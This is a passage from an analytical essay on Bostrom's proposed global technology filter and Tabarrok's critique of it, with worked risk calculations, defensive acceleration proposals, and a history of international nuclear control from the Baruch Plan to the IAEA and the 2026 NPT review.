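One commenter replied that a state with immensely powerful AI would have nothing to fear from dissenters and so no reason to kill them. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom's proposal doesn't assume such AI. Another commenter suggested that close surveillance might be needed only for a temporary "time of perils". Tabarrok replied that this works only if people have a reliable way to take the powers back. That is a good answer, because requiring several parties to agree before the system operates, as Bostrom suggests, does not ensure that anyone could later dismantle it.

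Tabarrok also expects a global government to develop dangerous technologies for its own use. Besides the nuclear weapons and AI monitoring that Bostrom describes, Tabarrok thinks it would seek biological weapons, killer drones and anything else that increased its advantage over its subjects, while forbidding them to develop antidotes. A government without rivals would need new weapons less than competing states do, but it might still want them to use against rebels.

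Tabarrok is less persuasive about AI. In the essay, he treats the monitoring system as an enormous risk in itself and asserts that AI safety researchers all agree. When a commenter asked for evidence, he admitted that he had no survey. In the same reply, he described Bostrom's AI as "just a machine learning classifier", which is hard to reconcile with his alarm in the essay.

### A worked example

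Some invented numbers show how these errors add up. Suppose that 1,000 technologies are on the way. Two are devastating, 20 are protective, and the other 978 are neither. A global filter catches 90% of the devastating ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, which would be impressive given how little anyone knows about future inventions. The average results are:

| Technologies | Total | Blocked | Let through |
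|---|---|---|---|
| Devastating | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Protective | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Neither | 978 | 48.9 | 929.1 |
| All | 1,000 | 51.7 | 948.3 |

On average, the filter stops about 52 technologies, fewer than two of them devastating. If its errors are independent, it has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of catching both devastating technologies, which leaves a 19% chance that at least one gets through. With 20 devastating technologies instead of two, the chance of catching them all would be only about 12%.

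A filter would probably block protective technologies more often than other harmless ones, because vaccine research, for example, is much easier to mistake for bioweapons research than bicycle research is. Losing one protective technology in 20 might be tolerable, but if the filter wrongly blocked half of them, people would lose ten in 20.

The filter lowers net risk only if the risk it removes (r × e) is greater than the combined risks it adds through permanent capture (c), false blocks (b), and transition and enforcement (t).

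Suppose, again for illustration, that r, the risk addressed, is 10% over a century. The filter catches both devastating technologies 81% of the time, but narrower measures would have prevented about 20% of the risk anyway, so e, the share that only the filter would prevent, is roughly 0.6. The filter removes 6 percentage points of risk. If c is 5%, b 1.5% and t 0.5%, it also adds 7 points, which leaves the world slightly less safe.

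If c is halved to 2.5%, the added risk falls to 4.5 points, and the same filter lowers net risk by 1.5 points. The filter lowers net risk only when c is below 4%, and nobody can estimate the chance of a permanent global tyranny that precisely. Two people who agree about every technology and every filtering error could therefore still disagree about whether the filter makes us safer.

Estimates of r differ even more. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2023) used answers from a forecasting tournament to estimate the annual chance of human extinction once people can engineer much deadlier viruses. Half of the 170 participants were experts on the risks, and half were "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions. The experts' forecasts implied a chance of 0.02286%, about 140 times the 0.00016% implied by the superforecasters' forecasts.

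Over a century, those rates come to about 2.3% for the experts and 0.016% for the superforecasters. With e at 0.6, a filter would remove 1.4 percentage points of risk on the experts' figures and 0.01 on the superforecasters'. A capture risk of 1.5% would outweigh either benefit, even with no false blocks and a peaceful transition. But the forecasts cover only extinction from engineered biology, so a global filter would address a higher total risk.

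### Does every danger have an antidote?

Tabarrok's alternative to the filter is "wide and fast" progress, in which many people invent at once and inventions arrive quickly. He modifies Bostrom's urn so that one ball can change how dangerous another is. Bioterrorism would be less threatening if vaccines or protective equipment were cheap and good enough. Stronger buildings or technology that let people live far apart could limit the damage from easily made nuclear bombs. Growing wealth also helps by making safety more affordable.

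The argument requires every dangerous technology (black ball) to have its own antidote among the beneficial ones (white balls). Tabarrok finds this almost certain because people have probably made more than 500 million inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball, which suggests that white balls vastly outnumber black ones. But this shows only that there are many candidate antidotes, and inventions such as kitchen appliances would do nothing to stop an engineered plague.

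He also assumes that technological maturity, when invention has gone about as far as it can, is safe. That requires every danger to have been neutralized by then, which Bostrom doubts. He thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, and that destruction may keep its advantage over protection even at maturity.

A commenter asked readers whether they were confident that humanity would survive if everyone on Earth discovered every possible technology tomorrow. Tabarrok replied that this is a matter of opinion. If so, his case for speed also rests on an opinion. He adds in an appendix that if technological maturity is not safe, the long future that makes existential risk so important becomes less likely, and progress may still be worthwhile for its benefits along the way.

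Tabarrok's simplest illustration is an urn with two balls, a danger and its antidote, where people must either draw both or stop inventing forever. Suppose that stopping lets humanity survive for 1,000 centuries before a natural disaster kills everyone, while drawing the balls gives an even chance of immediate extinction or of surviving indefinitely. If every century of survival is equally valuable, drawing has the higher expected value once the survivors last more than 2,000 centuries, because half of that is more than 1,000. This justifies a 50% risk of extinction only if the survivors would last that long and people have no third option, such as waiting to learn which ball is which.

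Wide progress helps because the danger and the antidote may come out together. If an urn holds *n* balls and people draw *k* at a time, the chance that the antidote arrives before the danger or alongside it is

1/2 + (k − 1) / (2(n − 1))

With 100 balls, drawing one at a time gives a 50% chance. Drawing ten at a time raises it to about 55%, and drawing 50 at a time raises it to about 75%. Tabarrok is right that larger handfuls raise the chance, but the effect is small unless each handful contains a large share of what is left to discover.

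More inventions also mean more chances of drawing a black ball, as Tabarrok's own appendix shows. He estimates that humanity's record so far would not be surprising if each batch of 100,000 inventions had a 99.993% chance of being safe. But at that level of safety, people making 3 billion inventions a year would have only about a 12% chance of surviving the year. He presents this as an upper bound on the risk, and notes that anyone who reached that point would have seen many more safe inventions, which would lower the bound. Even so, wide progress compensates for the extra draws only if enough antidotes arrive in time.

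Discovering an antidote is also different from using it. Tabarrok suggests that technology for reshaping a planet's atmosphere would be less dangerous if people could settle other planets. The commenter pointed out that people could know how to build a settlement without having built one. Protection has to work everywhere because an attacker might need to use a weapon only once.

Tabarrok answered by defining an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both arrive together. For a virus that costs $5 per infection, the antidote might be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. This definition protects his claim about simultaneous discovery, but it makes it harder to believe that every danger has an antidote.

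### When faster invention lowers risk

People are exposed to a dangerous technology until its antidote arrives. Suppose the technology appears in year 20, the antidote appears in year 40, and each year between them carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%. Doubling the pace of invention moves the dates to years 10 and 20, which halves the exposure and cuts the risk to just under 10%. The danger arrives 10 years sooner but the antidote arrives 20 years sooner, which is why Tabarrok says acceleration favours later technologies.

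Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar argument with an economic model. Acceleration reduces the time people spend at each level of technology and makes them richer sooner. Richer people will sacrifice more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall. According to the abstract of a later version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

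The benefit from wealth depends on a planner who chooses safety policies well. Tabarrok mainly complains that governments choose them badly, so he cannot rely fully on this part of the model. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* made the related objection that states may pay for dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they become.

Shortening the exposure also does little if someone would use the technology almost immediately. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% a year, the chance over ten years is 99.9%, so cutting the exposure from 20 years to ten barely reduces the risk.

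Faster progress does not reduce the risk when the danger lies in the act of discovery, as in an experiment that might go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, unlike state risk, which builds up over time. If acceleration only brings the experiments forward, their total risk stays the same. It increases if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. Suppose running one experiment a year carries a 0.1% annual risk, and running two carries 0.4%. Twenty experiments then carry a total risk of about 2% at the slower pace and 4% at the faster one.

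*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) calls the danger of making a discovery "step risk" and argues that, even without AI, total step risk from new technologies is generally far higher than total state risk. If that is right, Tabarrok's case for speed applies to the smaller part of the risk.

Much also depends on what ends the dangerous period. In Clancy's baseline model, science lets people engineer deadlier viruses, and the danger ends only when something outside ordinary academic science, such as transformative AI, changes society. Accelerating science by a year would then start the danger a year earlier without ending it any sooner. Clancy calculates that such a programme would also have to cut annual extinction risk by about 2% to break even on extinction, but he estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality risk by only about 0.26%.

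Clancy also considers the possibility that science eventually ends the danger, and finds some evidence for it. Researchers respond quickly to crises, and roughly 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The tournament experts' forecasts implied a 0.41% annual chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 1% of humanity between 2030 and 2050, falling to 0.13% later in the century. The superforecasters' figure fell only from 0.06% to 0.05%. He notes that nobody knows how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to science.

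Institutions may also fail to keep up with new technology. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) calls this the "pacing problem", which arises partly because interest groups lobby against change and partly because good rules require people to anticipate a technology's effects. If a new danger appeared every ten years and a government needed eight years to deal with each, one at a time, it would resolve every danger before the next appeared. If invention doubled in speed but government didn't, a danger would appear every five years and the government would fall three years further behind each time. It would finish dealing with the tenth danger 35 years after that danger appeared.

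Such a mismatch is not always harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, and that developers may hold it back until safeguards are ready.

### Can anyone tell which technologies are dangerous?

The most important reply from the essay's commenters is that some technologies are plainly more dangerous than others. One wrote that in many cases we can be confident that another 10,000 hours of research would not change our view of the best action. Where people lack that confidence, the commenter would prefer that they learn more and avoid accelerating in the meantime.

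Tabarrok accepted part of this but replied that knowing the right policy does not make governments adopt it. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, he wrote, yet almost every country has them. He would let individuals choose what to research, because competition constrains them and others who choose differently hedge against their mistakes.

If individual scientists can recognize that bioweapons research is dangerous, a government agency can too, so Tabarrok's objection must rest more on governments' incentives than on ignorance of the future. Hedging also works poorly against a black ball. If 99 laboratories refuse to build a weapon and one builds it, the 99 refusals protect no one unless one of those laboratories has an antidote.

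In another exchange, about what counts as a black ball, a commenter named Zach objected that the term already implies that masks and vaccines won't save us, so it makes no sense to propose them as an alternative to surveillance. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. Both are right, but that leaves open how often a dangerous technology will have no adequate defence except surveillance, which we can't determine by counting past inventions.

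### Between a global filter and no filter

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. This can work even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of inventions matters. A vaccine developed before the virus can prevent a pandemic, and developing it soon afterward shortens the time in which a disaster could happen.

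The principle depends on people having some warning. Bostrom imagines that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so pulling one out drags others along. He would discourage work on bioweapons, hesitate to accelerate the development of DNA synthesis machines, and promote tools for monitoring disease outbreaks or detecting secret weapons programmes.

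The mathematician John von Neumann was more pessimistic. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". He thought military science could be kept secret for perhaps only half a decade. Clancy observes that a few years might still be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the virus, filters clean indoor air, and laboratories everywhere can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay home when they are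 infected, and the outbreak dies out without coercion.

Buterin and Tabarrok both worry that the authority could itself be the source of the danger. But Buterin does not favour speeding up everything, because he thinks that where attack is easier than defence, doing so leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by posing as a protector. He also wants public funding for open-source defences that are hard to sell at a profit, as they often are, and he wants no central body to control that funding.

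In *d/acc*, Buterin responds to the objection that defences may take decades while superintelligent AI could be only a few years away. In that case, he supports legal liability for harm and, if something stronger proves necessary, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. One option would let industrial AI chips run only if three international bodies signed an authorization every week. Each signature would apply to all the chips at once, so it would be hard to exempt an army. This is a narrow global filter, and Buterin calls it a stopgap because what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

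*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive acceleration would be enough, because defences would have to work in every important domain. Excellent protection against hacking will not help against a biological virus. It still sees some use for the approach, citing DNA synthesis monitoring as a cheap measure that could reduce some biological risks.

Regulators could also limit how quickly companies scale up a technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator who caps the scale of a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Wider use of the technology produces some of this evidence, but the rest comes only with time, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Scaling up slowly preserves the option of stopping before it is too late.

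They prove that the best such cap gives the strongest worst-case guarantee, even when the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. This reduces the need to predict dangers, which is one of Tabarrok's concerns. The result doesn't address capture, because the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society.

A government can also prepare to regulate without doing so yet. Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend this for AI in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that the state should build its ability to regulate competently while avoiding overregulation in the short term, which means expanding state capacity before scope. Tabarrok's environmental example illustrates the risk that a later government might use that capacity for something else.

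Tabarrok concedes that more moderate policing of nuclear weapons, AI and bioweapons could easily reduce some risks, and he thinks this is much more likely to help than a global Panopticon. He would rather speed up good technologies than ban bad ones, because a mistaken subsidy usually does less damage than a mistaken ban. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he is more sceptical about regulating AI. He allows that governments might set some reasonable rules against misuse, but calls them poor stewards of the technology.

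In the worked example, narrow measures would prevent 20% of a 10% risk, or 2 percentage points. If they added half a point of risk through capture, false blocks and enforcement, the net gain would be 1.5 points. The global filter's net gain would be no larger even if its capture risk were halved. Bostrom supports narrow measures too, but warns that their protection covers "only special subsets of scenarios, and might be temporary". They work far better against nuclear weapons, whose materials are scarce, than against a virus that anyone could make at home.

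## International control of nuclear weapons, from the Baruch Plan to inspections

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to find a way to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Only the United States had the bomb, and American officials expected to lose that monopoly within five to twenty years. Governments spent the rest of the year arguing over a system to control nuclear work worldwide. They failed to agree, and about two decades later they built a much weaker one. Its long record lets us partly test both Bostrom's hopes for global governance and Tabarrok's doubts.

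### Owning the dangerous steps

The American plan came from five consultants to the State Department, who worked on it for about seven weeks. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the central idea. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a treaty outlawing the bomb, with inspectors to enforce it, offered no prospect of security. Most people at the time had such a treaty in mind. Historians usually call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who supervised the work.

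The same mines, reactors and enrichment plants (which concentrate the rare isotope uranium-235) can supply power stations or bombs. An inspector would therefore have to judge what a government intended to do with a legal plant. The consultants cited an estimate that one large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as meters. They doubted that good scientists would take a job that was mostly auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the engineers they were watching. Governments that suspected each other of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

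They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own everything dangerous. It alone would mine uranium and thorium, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and study atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors under licence. The consultants expected roughly half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's plants and the rest from licensed ones.

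This filter would have blocked little harmless science. It might have missed some dangers, though, because the licensed power reactors were to run on "denatured" fuel, which has an additive that makes it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues thought that a country diverting fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium but poorly for plutonium, and in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with plutonium that officials later described as reactor-grade. The consultants had planned for such mistakes. They proposed that the authority do its own research and keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work, which partly answers Tabarrok's complaint that officials must judge technologies before anyone understands them.

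The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. The consultants said control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Seven decades later, Bostrom imagined a similar world of "easy nukes". Success with uranium would therefore be weak evidence that a similar authority could control pathogens or AI, though some campaigners now cite nuclear precedents for controlling AI.

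Tabarrok predicts that a global filter would develop dangerous technology for itself, and the proposed authority would have been the only body legally allowed to study atomic explosives. The consultants worried more that a country would seize the plants on its soil. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that other countries would be warned by a seizure and still be able to respond. The authority would have had global reach but a very narrow scope and no army, and it would have depended on independent states to defend it. These limits make permanent capture much less likely than under a world government, but they also weaken enforcement.

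### Baruch's veto clause and the order of steps

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, who accepted most of the plan but wanted to add penalties. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, listed the crimes he wanted punished, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work. He also insisted that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

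Baruch wanted to remove the veto because there would be little time to respond to a violation. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But removing the veto would have given the authority no soldiers, and punishing a great power would still have meant fighting it. The principles that the commission eventually adopted allowed that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, according to the New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Removing the veto would arguably have added little deterrence, while requiring Moscow to let a mostly pro-American majority authorize a war against it.

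The order of steps caused at least as much trouble. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the authority first survey and take control of raw materials, then plants and stockpiles. The United States would release its secrets in stages and could keep making bombs until a later date that governments would negotiate. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the important plants would still be in the United States. Baruch kept this order, promising that the United States would stop making bombs once controls and punishments were working.

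To the Soviets, the Baruch Plan meant that foreign geologists would map their uranium at the start, while the Americans would surrender their weapons at the end. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, his plan called for governments to outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws against violations within six. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so only the Americans would have disarmed, with no way to find out what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

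Negotiators often solve such problems by trading small concessions. That was difficult here because the Soviet Union relied on secrecy for its security, while the United States relied on its bombs. A country can dismantle bombs a few at a time, but it cannot hide its mines and factories again once inspectors have found them.

The commission approved a report based on Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946. Ten members voted in favour and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that the report left control outside the Security Council system, that its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union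 tested its first bomb in August 1949.

It is hard to identify softer terms that both governments would have accepted. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were unhappy with the rigid American position. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

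### World government and the risk of creating one

Some people thought that controlling the bomb was not enough while states could still go to war. Time's *Einstein on Politics* quotes a November 1945 article in which Albert Einstein argued that war was inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and hand over all their military strength to it. He thought the United States should give the secret of the bomb to this government, but not to the Soviet Union or the United Nations. A longer text in Papers Past, a newspaper archive, includes his suggestion that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the constitution, since it was the only founder without the bomb. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but less than he feared another war.

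The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was less hopeful in *The Atomic Issue*, an essay written soon after World War II. He wrote that two or three great powers dominated the world, and that the United Nations barely limited their sovereignty or reduced their distrust of each other, even though a common danger gave them a reason to unite.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was prepared to see international control imposed without consent. In August 1945, in *The Bomb and Civilization*, Russell (1945) hoped that after the next world war some power would be strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". He thought the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament, perhaps by fighting one or two short wars, but he doubted that it would. In 1946 he argued that if the Soviet Union refused to join an international government, the West should put pressure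 on it even at the risk of war, though he expected the Soviets to give in. In a 1959 BBC interview he agreed that he had been willing to go to war, saying that it is no use making a threat unless you are prepared to have your bluff called.

Transition risk is the chance that an attempt to create an authority will itself cause a catastrophe. It is part of *t* in the inequality for net risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same term for an unrelated risk, that of making discoveries.

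To see why Russell's argument was tempting, suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a 50% chance of nuclear war over the next half-century. An ultimatum has an 80% chance of producing a world government, which would cut the risk to 5%, and a 20% chance of causing a war at once. The total chance of war after an ultimatum is then 24% (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%), less than half the original risk. But if the chance of war without an ultimatum were only 20%, the ultimatum would make war more likely. Most of Russell's case depends on his confidence that war would come sooner or later.

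The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so a war then might have killed millions without threatening humanity's survival. By the 1980s the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads. If a great war was inevitable, an early one would have been less dangerous to the species. Eighty years without a nuclear war are evidence that such a war wasn't inevitable, but weaker evidence than they seem, because several crises might have led to one.

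Russell's method also affects what kind of government results. Einstein saw this problem in *Atomic War or Peace*, a 1947 article that Andrew Sullivan (2008) reprints in part in *Einstein Writes*. He believed that world government was certain to come and that the question was how much harm it would involve. If it came after another world war, the victor would impose it and would have to keep the human race permanently under arms to maintain it. A war or an ultimatum therefore makes the transition more dangerous and also raises the risk of capture.

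Einstein's own proposal carried transition risk. He was willing to begin without the Soviet Union, and he wanted to deny members the right to leave, which he admitted might lead to civil war. In *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, David Blitz traces Einstein's disagreement with Russell in 1947 over the roles of the two superpowers and the immediate steps to peace. By 1955, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, the two men could sign a joint appeal against nuclear war.

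### The weaker filter that states built

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that countries do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. In return, members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all members promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Nearly every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

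Governments thus chose almost exactly the arrangement that Barnard and colleagues had called hopeless. Nations own their enrichment plants and reactors, and inspectors try to make sure the nations use them lawfully.

The checks, known as safeguards, begin with declarations. A government tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and gives it the designs of its facilities. Operators keep accounts for each part of a plant, much as a bank does for cash, and regularly measure what is there. Inspectors then compare the books with the material itself, weighing containers and testing samples. Between visits, seals and cameras reveal whether anyone has moved anything. The basic calculation is

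material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and ends with 102 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may come from theft, poor measurement, or plutonium stuck in the pipes.

Eight kilograms of plutonium is what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency bases its timetable on how long the conversion would take:

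| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate time to turn it into a bomb | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

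Compared with the time needed to make a bomb, the goals are tight for spent fuel but loose for the most dangerous materials. A government with plutonium already in metal form might need only seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet their one-month goal and still be too late. The plutonium in big plants is also hard to measure precisely. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and the measurement error is 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Cameras, seals and more frequent measurements make a diversion harder to hide but do not remove the problem. The consultants would have dealt with it by forbidding any country to own such a plant.

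They were too pessimistic about staffing. The IAEA covers the whole world with roughly the number of inspectors they expected a single enrichment plant to need. This is possible partly because instruments have improved and partly because most governments have nothing to hide and cooperate.

### From Kennedy's warning to North Korea's exit

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them when he spoke. Nine have them now: the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, so the difference shows that something restrained them, but not what it was.

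South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. It had completed six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989. The government dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991, and in 1993 admitted having built them. Inspectors had no part in the decision to disarm, which owed more to the end of the Cold War, the departure of Cuban troops from Angola, and the government's wish to end its isolation. Inspectors later compared years of production records with the remaining uranium, which gave other countries grounds to believe that South Africa had not kept a bomb.

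The system's worst failure was in Iraq, an NPT member. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, but they discovered a large secret weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them far greater powers. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in undeclared buildings that the inspectors had not entered. Iraq had enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. The consultants had warned in 1946 that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. Iraq's method was familiar, but most experts regarded it as obsolete and almost nobody expected a country to use it.

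The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that requires a country to declare much more, including its mines, research and manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take swabs that reveal microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

The opposite mistake followed in 2003. Inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later found that it had not. Inspectors can be right and still be unable to make a powerful government accept their findings.

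Inspectors caught North Korea cheating, but nobody stopped it. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but chemical analysis of samples showed that it had done so several times and probably had more. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions between those dates, largely because its permanent members disagreed. Baruch had worried about this kind of deadlock, but abolishing the veto probably wouldn't have persuaded anyone to fight a war in Korea.

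### Iran and the 2026 treaty review

Iran's case remains unresolved. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

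The IAEA also cannot find the uranium Iran had already enriched. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the last estimate as 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. This uranium was enriched to as much as 60%, so it contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

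Attacks on nuclear facilities resumed in a new war that began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026). Inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites by 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

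The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. It also ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium Iran had. Whether this lowered the risk depends on where the stockpile is now, which neither the inspectors nor, apparently, the attackers know. Other governments may also conclude that admitting inspectors won't protect them from attack and might even help an enemy choose targets.

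The dispute spread to the treaty's review conference, which ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and complained that the final draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Mark Goodman argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, since similar disputes also caused the 2015 and 2022 reviews to fail. A failed review leaves every obligation in force, and no member left the treaty after the two earlier failures. "Disastrous" may be too strong, but the members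 are unlikely to agree on tougher inspections if they cannot agree on a statement.

### How much of the restraint came from inspections

Inspections are only part of the reason that nine states have nuclear weapons today, rather than the 25 Kennedy warned of. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons work, and the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw its support. Cost and difficulty discouraged many others, because producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, expensive facilities that are hard to conceal.

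Five governments secretly pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT: Iraq, Libya, Syria, North Korea and, according to IAEA investigations, Iran. Inspectors alone stopped none of them. War ended Iraq's programme, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor. Libya gave up its programme after a shipment of centrifuge parts was intercepted and it negotiated with Britain and the United States. These cases fit Tabarrok's expectation that any filter will be obeyed selectively.

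The list is biased against inspectors, however, because it leaves out governments that never tried. A leader who expects inspectors to discover diverted nuclear material may decide that a bomb is not worth the sanctions and lost allies, and that success would go unrecorded. Inspections also help other forms of restraint work. American pressure on an ally is more effective when American officials know what the ally is doing, and suppliers can sell reactors more safely when inspectors account for the fuel. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, so neither had to rely on the other's assurances.

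Attacking a nuclear programme can delay it, but it can also convince a government that it needs a bomb and should hide the work better. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor before it began operating. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret programme, which inspectors missed for a decade.

The share of the risk that inspections prevented (*e*) is therefore probably well above zero, but no one can separate it from the effects of alliances and cost. The risks that inspections added are easier to judge, and they are small. The IAEA has no army, cannot make laws, and employs too few people to threaten anyone's liberty. Countries can expel its inspectors, as North Korea did, so there is almost no danger of permanent capture, but this weakness also lets determined governments escape inspection.

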